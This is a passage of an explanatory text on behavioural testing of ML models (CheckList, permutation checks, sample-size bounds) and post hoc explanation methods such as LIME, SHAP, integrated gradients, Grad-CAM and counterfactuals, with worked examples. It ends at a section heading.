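Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built these ideas into a test suite for language software, which they described in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*. (NLP stands for natural language processing.) The tester needs no access to the model's weights or training data. They draw a grid whose rows are abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation, typos or place names, and whose columns are three types of test:

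- A minimum functionality test consists of simple cases with known answers, much like a unit test.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the city named in a complaint to an airline, and requires the same prediction.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to the complaint must not make the model rate it as more positive.

Testers can generate the cases from templates. For example, a sentence with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing yields 1,000 variations on "I didn't love the food" if there are ten words for each slot.

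The researchers tested commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. These are some of the failure rates from 2019:

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
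| "The food is not poor" | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

Ordinary test data can miss such faults. Two research models correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation, yet they also failed simple negation tests. The percentages in the table are not the error rates customers would see. For the invariance and directional tests, the researchers altered real tweets to airlines and counted unwanted changes in the prediction, not wrong answers. For the minimum functionality tests, they wrote sentences to probe a particular weakness.

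Microsoft's own team then tried CheckList on its model, which it had already tested extensively. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people with experience of language software had two hours to test another model. Those working unaided found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with a list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, and participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, although a newcomer's ratings gave nearly identical totals. Later work, such as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), adapted CheckList's ways of altering text to large language models.

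### Label-permutation checks

A model may score well by recognising individual patients or samples, even if it has learned nothing about the disease. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) proposes a check for this that needs no new data. In one example, a model has to tell drug-resistant bacteria from others using microscope images of ten strains, five of each kind. There are many images, but all images of a strain share one label.

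The researchers shuffle the labels among the strains, so that five arbitrary strains are labelled "resistant". They train a new model on the false labels, test it against the same false labels and repeat this for other shuffles. There are 252 ways to choose five strains out of ten. The p-value is the share of these arrangements in which the model does at least as well as with the true labels. If the images contain a real sign of resistance, the true labels should be easier to learn than almost any false ones, and the p-value should be small.

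The model reached 72% accuracy with the true labels, but nearly a third of the label arrangements gave an accuracy at least as high (p = 0.31). The 72% is therefore poor evidence that the model can detect resistance.

High accuracy alone does not show that a model has found a meaningful difference between two groups. In another experiment, the researchers split handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A model told the groups apart about 99% of the time, but it could learn almost any other grouping of the ten digits equally well. The p-value was above 0.9. When the researchers rotated the first group by 45 degrees, accuracy rose only slightly, but the p-value fell to 0.008.

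A label-permutation check has two weaknesses. It can hardly detect anything when there are few strains. One task used only five, whose labels can be arranged in ten ways, so the p-value could not fall below 0.1 however good the model was. The check also misses any shortcut correlated with the true labels. If a laboratory photographed every resistant strain with one camera and the others with another, the true labels would be easier to learn than the false ones, and the model would pass. The rotation of the digits was an artificial cue of this kind. The check can therefore supplement an external test but not replace it.

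Retraining for every shuffle is also slow. The researchers cut one run from almost eleven hours to under half an hour by training most of the network once, without labels, and reusing it.

### A list of good practices for surgical AI

Splitting data or reporting scores poorly can undermine an otherwise good set of tests. Reinke and colleagues asked 92 experts from 68 institutions which mistakes people make when they test AI on surgical video. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer individually, receive feedback on the group's answers and revise their own. The group agreed on 18 pitfalls and 124 good practices.

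Six of the pitfalls concern data, seven concern the choice of measures, and five concern how researchers average and report results. To avoid them, the group advises teams to choose the data split before the analysis and to link each threshold to a clinical decision. It also advises them to name in advance the failures that would rule out release regardless of the average score, and to limit their conclusions to the conditions they tested. The group intends teams to pick the practices that suit their project and does not present the list as a compliance test.

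Some of the advice concerns choices that look harmless, such as how to average scores over frames, operations and phases of surgery. When the researchers ranked ten programs by their scores, changing the averaging method put a different program first in 80% of the alternative rankings. The experiments show that poor practice distorts scores, but the study did not measure whether models tested according to the list do better in hospitals.

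### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a model passes all n of its tests. Its failure rate is probably low, but how low depends on n. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. As p rises, a clean result becomes less likely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of a clean result has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

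Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They advised using it when there were more than 30 cases.

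| Cases, all passed | Rule of three | Exact bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 20% | 18.1% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A team that tests 300 cases and sees no failures can therefore say that the failure rate is probably no higher than 1%. If patients over 80 make up 5% of those cases, there are only 15 of them, and the bound for that group is 18%. A model that fails one in every six patients over 80 would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 15 tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists apply the rule to age and sex groups in the same way. To lower the bound for the over-80s to 1%, the team needs to test 299 of them without a failure. It could test about 6,000 patients at random, or it could deliberately recruit more older patients and then reweight the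 overall score.

One failure in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 470 cases in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

The calculation assumes that each test case is a random draw from the cases the model will receive in use. Error-free results on 300 scans from one hospital don't guarantee a low error rate at another, and 300 daytime drives without a failure don't put a limit on the failure rate at night. The formula uses only the number of cases, so the bound is the same whether or not those cases represent actual use.

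It also assumes that the cases are independent. Video frames recorded half a second apart show nearly the same scene, so a model that handles one will probably handle the next. Patel and Jung's 6,019 frames from one lidar collection came from only 150 recordings, so they are weaker evidence for a 1% limit than their number suggests. Across two lidar collections, the researchers' method gave a definite answer in 168 of 240 comparisons when they counted frames as independent, but in only 5 when they counted recordings. Reinke and colleagues found that allowing for the dependence between frames of the same operation made the margins of error about twice as wide in one surgical task and 7 to 13 times as wide in another.

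### Checking many subgroups

Small subgroups also produce false alarms. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for everyone, and a team tests it on 20 subgroups of 50 people each. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and the worst subgroup will typically score in the low 80s. The team might spend weeks trying to fix a nonexistent fault. If it applies a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate to each of 20 independent subgroups, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

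The risk of false reassurance also grows with the number of bounds. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns that many separate 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence in all of them together. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of being wrong by the number of bounds. For 20 subgroups, each bound is then allowed a 0.25% chance of being wrong, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6, and each subgroup needs about 600 error-free cases to reach a 1% bound.

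This makes testing expensive, so a team should name the few subgroups that matter most before it starts. It can still look at others, but it should check any bad score there on new cases before concluding that the system performs poorly for that subgroup.

### Setting the pass mark and choosing the testers

A team that sets the limits for passing after seeing the results can always find some that the model meets. Lonkar therefore requires the team to set the limits before anyone examines the test results, and does not allow the team to relax them afterwards. Patel and Jung saved their limits in a dated record before computing any outcome, and identified the analyses they added later. The team also needs to set the number of test cases in advance. A team that keeps testing until it gets 300 cases in a row without a failure, and ignores the earlier failures, has not shown a failure rate below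 1%.

Each serious kind of error needs its own limit. A program that reads ten fields on an invoice could always get the amount wrong and the other nine fields right, and its average accuracy would still be 90%. Under Lonkar's rule, a program passes only if the upper bound on the rate of each critical error, not just the observed rate, is below that error's limit. For a limit of 0.1%, this requires at least 2,995 independent cases without that error.

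Limiting one kind of error can increase another. In Patel and Jung's frame-by-frame analysis, thresholds carried over to new conditions sometimes kept wrong detections below 1%, but did so by rejecting at least 71% of the correct ones. A car that ignores most of the vehicles around it is unsafe, so Patel and Jung also call for a limit on missed objects.

The people who answer for the consequences should set these limits, because the acceptable rate of misread payments is a business decision. Wiesbrock proposes a process that testers can run independently of the developers, without access to the model's internals. Independent testers have less reason to want the model to pass, and they can keep the test data away from the developers. The bugs found by Microsoft's team show that the developers' knowledge is still useful. It makes sense for developers to run data checks and perturbation tests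 while they build the model, and for a separate team to hold the final test set and use it only once.

### Can any test set cover everything?

Wiesbrock accepts that testing can't rule out every failure. People can probably always find some image that a network gets wrong, such as a panda that it labels a gibbon, so testers can't reject a model for a single failure. They can estimate how often the model fails in a defined setting. For a driverless train, Wiesbrock would list the weather, track layouts, signals and obstacles that the train may meet, estimate how often each occurs, and draw test cases in those proportions. The testers stop when they have enough cases to show, at the agreed level of confidence, that the failure rate is below its limit.

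This answers the objection for common failures but only partly for rare ones. A condition that nobody listed will have no test cases. Very low failure rates also take enormous samples to establish. A bound of one in a million requires three million independent test cases without a failure. This is why estimates of the test miles a self-driving car needs are so high, and it is one reason some researchers try to prove properties of networks mathematically. Targeted tests such as CheckList can find a rare fault with far fewer cases if someone thinks to look for it, but they cannot show how often it will occur. A team can also restrict the system to the conditions it tested. For example, a hospital that has tested a model only on adults can set the software to reject children's scans.

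## How do explanation methods show what a model relied on?

Tests can show that a loan model makes more mistakes for one group of applicants than for another, but they rarely show which features led to the mistakes. Post hoc explanation methods are meant to find those features. Some alter a model's inputs and record how its predictions change, so they work on almost any model. Others need access to the model's internal calculations because they use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an input changes.

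The common methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question | Covers | Usual data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation importance | How much worse would the model do without the information in this feature? | Whole model | Tables |
| LIME | Which features matter among cases similar to this one? | One prediction | Tables, text, images |
| SHAP | How far did each feature move this prediction from the average? | One prediction | Tables |
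| Integrated gradients | How much did each pixel or word add, compared with a blank input? | One prediction | Images, text |
| Grad-CAM | Which regions of the image support this answer? | One prediction | Images |
| Counterfactual explanation | What change to the input would have changed the answer? | One prediction | Tables |

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when one feature stops carrying information. The tester takes a table of cases with known outcomes and shuffles the values in just one column. If the column is late payments, each borrower now has somebody else's late payments. The model then predicts every case again, without retraining.

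The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the technique in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, generalised it to other models and defined a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

reliance = error after shuffling / error before shuffling

A ratio of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the error doubles. Other researchers use the difference between the two errors instead.

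A single shuffle can be lucky or unlucky. To avoid this, Fisher and colleagues give each case every other case's value in turn. In this invented example, a model predicts default for anyone with at least one late payment:

| Borrower | Late payments | Outcome | Prediction | Wrong predictions after four swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | Default | Default | 3 |
| B | 1 | Default | Default | 3 |
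| C | 0 | Repaid | Repaid | 2 |
| D | 0 | Repaid | Repaid | 2 |
| E | 0 | Default | Repaid | 2 |

Before the swaps, the model makes one error in five predictions, or 20%. After the swaps, it makes 12 errors in 20 predictions, or 60%, so its reliance on late payments is 60% divided by 20%, or 3.

Shuffling treats the features as independent. If a table contains both age and years in the current job, the shuffle may produce a 22-year-old who has held a job for thirty years. The training data contains no such person, and the model's errors on impossible borrowers are poor evidence about real ones. Shuffling can also understate the importance of related features. If a model uses both monthly and yearly income, shuffling one leaves the other intact, so each may look less important than income is to the model. Fisher and colleagues describe a conditional version that measures only the information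 in a feature that the other features don't supply.

A lender could instead retrain the model without the postcode and compare the errors of the two models. This shows whether the developers need the postcode, but not how much the existing model uses it, because the new model may recover the same information from other features.

Two equally accurate models can rely on different features, which is one consequence of underspecification. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate how much reliance on a feature varies across all models of a given type that are almost as accurate as a reference model. Developers can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy if even the highest value is low. If the lowest value is high, all of these models depend heavily on the feature.

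They used this range to study COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Using criminal records from Broward County, Florida, they found that race, sex and features that stand in for them were probably not the main factors in its scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate models they studied relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which they could not check directly.

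Permutation importance takes little computation. Ten shuffles for each of 20 features on 1,000 cases require 200,000 predictions and no retraining. Swapping every pair of cases would require 999,000 predictions per feature, so Fisher and colleagues also offer a faster version that exchanges values between two halves of the data. The main practical limit is that the tester needs known outcomes, so a lender cannot run the method on today's applicants. The method also does not explain any single refusal.

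### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it four years before they worked on CheckList. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the input. For text, delete random words. For an image, divide it into patches of similar pixels and grey out some of them. For a table, change some of the values.
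2. Run the complex model on every copy and record its predictions.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original: weight = exp(−distance² / σ²). The number σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a simple model to these predictions, so that the copies with the largest weights count most.

The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features. If f is the complex model and g the simple one, the program chooses g to make this total as small as possible:

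total = sum over all copies of weight × (f's prediction − g's prediction)²

The program also limits how many features g may use, so that a person can read the result. For a model that predicts flu, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

The size of the neighbourhood can decide the result. Take an invented model that predicts a 10% risk of default if debts are below 40% of income and a 30% risk otherwise, and an applicant with debts of 50%. With only five copies, the fit uses these numbers:

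| Debts (% of income) | 35 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted risk | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Weight if σ = 5 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.0001 |
| Weight if σ = 15 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.37 |

With σ = 5, the fitted line is almost flat, and each extra point of debt adds about 0.002 percentage points to the risk. With σ = 15, it adds about 0.5. The slopes differ because only the wider neighbourhood gives much weight to the jump at 40%. Both lines describe the model correctly within their own neighbourhoods, but the first suggests debt had no influence on this applicant's prediction, while the second suggests it had a large one.

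LIME also assumes that a simple model can fit the complex one near the case being explained. If the predictions change sharply and irregularly even there, no weighted sum will match them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the mismatch and showing it to the user. The altered copies must also be able to reveal the cause. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", greying out patches will not expose this, because the colour is everywhere in the image. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same case can give somewhat different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in how LIME fits its explanations.

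The time needed to explain a prediction depends on how fast the complex model runs. In 2016, an explanation using 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, while one explanation for a large image network took about ten minutes.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the gains from cooperation among the players. In an explanation, the features are the players, and Shapley values divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among them.

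Suppose a lender's model predicts a 30% risk of default for an applicant, against an average of 10%. The model uses debt (D), late payments (L) and postcode (P), and the lender wants to divide the extra 20 percentage points among them. The calculation starts from the model's predictions when only some features are known:

| Known features | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| D | 14% |
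| L | 18% |
| P | 12% |
| D and L | 24% |
| D and P | 18% |
| L and P | 22% |
| D, L and P | 30% |

The postcode adds 2 points on its own (from 10% to 12%) but 6 points on top of debt and late payments (from 24% to 30%). Its contribution therefore depends on the order in which the lender adds the features. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

| Order | D adds | L adds | P adds |
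| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D, L, P | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| D, P, L | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| L, D, P | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| L, P, D | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| P, D, L | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| P, L, D | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 10 | 4 |

Debt contributes 6 points, late payments 10 and the postcode 4, which together make up the 20 points.

The general formula gives the same result without listing every order. For a feature i in a model with M features, it goes through every set S of the other features:

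φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known, |S| is the number of features in S, 3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the postcode, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it contains only debt, 1/6 when it contains only late payments and 1/3 when it contains both. The sum is (1/3 × 2) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/3 × 6) = 4.

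*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), a framework based on Shapley values, which other researchers had already used to explain models. The paper showed that six existing methods, including LIME, describe a prediction as a starting value plus one contribution per feature. It also proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature contributes zero, and a feature's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature's effect stays the same or grows in every combination of features. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three.

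### What a lender would ask about the postcode

A lender who sees that the postcode accounts for a fifth of the extra risk would need to know how the software handled the unknown features. Most models need a value for every feature. To get the 12% for the postcode alone, the software combines the applicant's postcode with the debts and late payments of past borrowers, then averages the predictions. It can use borrowers from all areas, which treats postcode as independent of debts and late payments, or only borrowers from the applicant's area.

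This choice can create or remove a feature's contribution. For example, a model might ignore the postcode when assessing borrowers from an area where people have unusually large debts. If the software fills in the unknown features using borrowers from everywhere, the postcode's contribution is zero. If it uses only borrowers from that area, the contribution is positive, because residents have higher predicted risks on average. The first method better shows whether the model uses the postcode, but it may rely on unrealistic combinations of features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the second method, then offer feature independence as a simplifying assumption. Their proof that the values are unique holds only once the user has chosen how to treat the unknown features.

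The lender may also want to know whether the postcode changed the decision. If it refuses everyone above 25%, subtracting the postcode's 4 points from 30% gives 26%, which suggests a refusal either way. But the model predicts 24% from debt and late payments alone, which would mean an approval. The two answers differ because the postcode has a larger effect in combination with the other features, and the Shapley value averages over all the combinations. (In additive interpretable models, each feature's effect on the score is the same whatever the values of the others.)

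Even a correct contribution does not explain why the postcode predicts default. The postcode may stand in for local unemployment or the residents' ethnicity, or its contribution may reflect leakage from target encoding. To find out, the lender could count how many past borrowers lived there, retrain the model without the postcode, and compare refusal rates between groups. It should also look at other applicants. Averaging the size of each feature's contributions over many applicants, ignoring plus and minus signs, gives a global ranking of the features.

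### The baseline and the cost of SHAP

The 20 points also depend on the choice of a 10% baseline. If the lender compared the applicant with recently approved borrowers whose average risk was 5%, the features' contributions would add up to 25 points.

A different baseline can even reverse the sign of a contribution. For a model that is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In the loan formula from the first section, two years in the current job subtracted 0.2 from the risk score compared with zero years. If borrowers have held their jobs for six years on average, the SHAP contribution is −0.1 × (2 − 6) = +0.4, so the same two years raise the score compared with the average. A lender that tells an applicant "your time in the job counted against you" should therefore add "compared with our average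 borrower".

Exact Shapley values quickly take too long to compute as features are added. Three features have 8 possible combinations, 20 have about a million and 30 have about a billion. Each combination requires many model runs to average over the unknown features. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast for every model as the number of features grows.

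Software therefore uses approximations or takes advantage of the model's structure. Kernel SHAP works with any model. It tries a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted sum to the predictions, as LIME does, but gives a combination of s known features this weight:

weight = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With ten features, a combination of one feature has 70 times the weight of a combination of five. If the program used every combination, these weights would produce exact Shapley values.

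*Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) reports that SHAP is among the most used explanation methods in biology and medicine, although it can be very slow. The paper lists faster versions for particular types of model: Linear SHAP for weighted sums, Tree SHAP for models built from decision trees and Deep SHAP for neural networks.

### Integrated gradients

A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, so adding the pixels one at a time takes 10,000 runs of the model for a single order. Integrated gradients avoids this by changing all the pixels together. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed the method for neural networks, whose gradients are easy to compute (*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 2017).

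The simplest use of a gradient is to measure how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. This can be misleading when the output has already reached its maximum. For example, a model with one input might have an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

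Integrated gradients instead follows the output all the way from a baseline, which for images is usually a completely black picture. The program creates a series of pictures that brighten in small steps from black to the real image. It calculates every pixel's gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for pixel i between b and x

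Here x is the real image and b is the baseline. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which accounts for the whole output.

The contributions should add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and for the baseline, so the user can check the calculation by summing them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of that difference, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. If the total is too far off, the user can add more steps.

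A good baseline contains no information and gives an output near zero. A black image usually meets both conditions, but any pixel that is black in the real image matches the baseline. Its measured contribution is therefore always zero, even if the model depends on that dark area.

When the researchers applied the method to a model that grades diabetic eye disease, most of the contributions for one retinal photograph came from a few spots that appeared to be lesions. The edges of these spots raised the predicted grade and their centres lowered it, which suggests that the model responds mainly to the boundary. The method also works on text. In a model that classifies questions, the words "how many" contributed to the prediction that the answer would be a number.

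Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are calculated exactly. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because the output rises only when that input does. Shapley values assign half to each input, because neither can raise the output from the baseline alone. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

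Mathematical proofs have not settled which explanation method to use. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to meet certain conditions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims. They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that meets each of four different sets of conditions. A user still has to decide which conditions matter for the task.

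### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a coarser heatmap with less computation. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, which pass small pattern detectors over an image. Each detector produces a map, which is a grid of numbers showing where its pattern appears. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and later ones can detect parts of objects.

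The method uses the maps from the last such layer. For a chosen answer, such as "pneumonia", the program calculates how much the score for that answer would change with each cell of each map. It averages these gradients over the map to get one weight per map, multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results. It then sets negative totals to zero:

weight of map k = average over all cells of (change in score / change in cell)

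heatmap = the larger of 0 and Σ (weight of map k × map k), in each cell

This invented image has only four cells and two maps:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map 1, weight 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 2, weight −0.3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 2.0 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Heatmap | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The software stretches the grid over the original image and colours it, so the top left corner would be the brightest.

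Grad-CAM needs no baseline and takes only one run of the model and part of one gradient calculation. It can also produce a separate heatmap for each answer. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" heatmap highlights the cat and the "dog" heatmap highlights the dog, whereas several older methods gave almost the same picture for both answers.

However, the method gives the user little detail. The researchers' networks produced a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so in an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. A small fracture or a distant pedestrian could fit inside one cell. The method also hides evidence against the answer because it sets negative totals to zero. It assumes that one average weight can represent a map's influence everywhere in the image.

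Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's heatmaps with a slower, more direct method, which covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how the score changes. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.25, where 1 would mean that they ordered the regions identically and 0 that their orders were unrelated. This agreement was weak, though stronger than that of three older methods, which scored between 0.17 and 0.22.

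A heatmap marks the area of an image that a model relied on, but that area can contain more than one feature. If the bright area on an X-ray covers both a collapsed lung and a chest tube, a doctor cannot tell which of them the model detected. To get around this problem, other methods measure how strongly a model responds to a concept that people have defined, such as stripes. Delzer and Bender describe these methods and others that group thousands of heatmaps to look for repeated patterns.

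### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may care more about what would have led to approval than about how much each input contributed to the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. For example, a lender could tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that they would have been approved with an income of £45,000.

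To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

total = λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance between x and x′

The first part penalises predictions that miss the target, and the second penalises large changes to the original input x. The program increases λ until the prediction is close enough to the target.

The user has to define distance because features have different units. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a person's value and the median) and add up the results. This makes changes to different features comparable and tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

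The applicant from the first section needed either one fewer missed payment or a debt ratio 12 points lower. If the median absolute deviation is 1 for missed payments and 10 points for the debt ratio, the distances are 1 and 1.2, so the missed payment is the smaller change. If the deviation for the debt ratio is 15 points instead, the second distance falls to 0.8 and the program recommends lower debt, even though the model is the same. Since the applicant can reduce debt but cannot undo a missed payment, the lender might do better to offer several counterfactuals than only the closest.

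Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures using a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes to each student's data that would give an average prediction. With a plain distance that ignored the features' different ranges, the search produced impossible earlier grades, including a negative one. With the weighted distance, it changed the exam score but not the earlier grades. For black students, it also changed race to white.

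Those results show that the model's predictions depend on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because the program reports only some of the changes that would alter the prediction. The same is true of the postcode in the loan example. Wachter and colleagues suggest that analysing many decisions statistically is generally a better way to find systematic bias than explaining single decisions.

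A counterfactual also assumes that a person can change one feature without affecting the others. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more will have spent no time in the new job, which raises the risk the loan formula calculates. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification partly because people can still use counterfactuals to spot errors in their records and partly because an accurate model of cause and effect would be very difficult to build and explain.

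Finding counterfactuals requires a new search for each person, often repeated from several random starting points to find different ones. Wachter and colleagues use gradients to guide the search, but models built from decision trees need other methods because their predictions change in jumps. For images, a change too small for a person to see may reverse the prediction without explaining anything. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues considered counterfactuals unreliable for images. Researchers have since built programs that aim for realistic changes, and in 2026 Delzer and Bender included several of them among the established methods.

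### Which methods are in use?

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI had some explanation method. Feature importance, a general ranking like the one permutation importance gives, was the most common at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. More than half used three or more methods. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, at 32% of uses. Tree SHAP suits these models well, which may partly explain the popularity of Shapley values.

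*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as the main post hoc methods for financial firms. In one example it cites, an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Such percentages are easy to read, but they do not show the baseline or whether a feature raised or lowered the premium. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think counterfactuals may be more suitable for ordinary customers.

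Delzer and Bender name integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the important methods for image models in 2026. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

The kinds of AI that financial firms use have changed since the 2024 survey. The Bank of England and the FCA published a new survey of 196 respondents on 26 October 2026. Generative AI now makes up 56% of the firms' AI systems, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024, large general-purpose models accounted for 17% of uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys.

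Attributions are most useful when a model has a modest number of features that people understand, such as debt and late payments. They are less useful for a language model, which may receive thousands of words and produce hundreds more. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants from banks and insurers reported that tracing how inputs lead to outputs was not fully effective for increasingly complex models. Several wanted risk managers to focus more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

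## How are explanations used to find faults before release?

Teams use explanations to look for faults that test scores don't reveal, such as a model that recognises the hospital instead of the disease. An explanation may be wrong, so it is only a reason for suspicion, and the team needs a test to confirm the fault. They can change the suspicious feature and see whether the predictions change, or score the model on data in which the feature is no longer correlated with the right answer.

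### The checking procedure

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before seeing any explanations, experts write down what the model ought to rely on and what it should ignore. In a pneumonia detector, the lungs should matter and text in the corner of the X-ray should not.
2. The team explains many predictions, including correct ones, since a shortcut usually gives the right answer on the available data.
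3. The experts look for influential features that are not on their list.
4. The team tests whether the model really uses the suspicious feature, and whether this does any harm.
5. The developers repair the data or the model, and the team tests the result.

Suppose SHAP values suggest that a loan model relies on the branch where the customer applied. The lender can swap the branch codes of 500 old applications and change nothing else. If the predicted risks hardly move, the explanation was wrong or the effect is small. If they move by several percentage points, the model does use the branch. That may still be harmless, because some branches may always have riskier customers. To find out, the lender needs to test the model on loans for which the old link between branch and default no longer holds, for example because a branch moved to another part of town. If the model does worse on those loans,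 relying on the branch is a fault.

The number of explanations matters too. If a shortcut affects one prediction in five, ten randomly chosen explanations will miss it about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If it affects one in a hundred, ten explanations will miss it 90% of the time, and the team needs about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, where a reviewer still has to notice the shortcut.

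It makes sense to do this work on tuning data, so that the test set stays untouched.

### A pneumonia model that people could read

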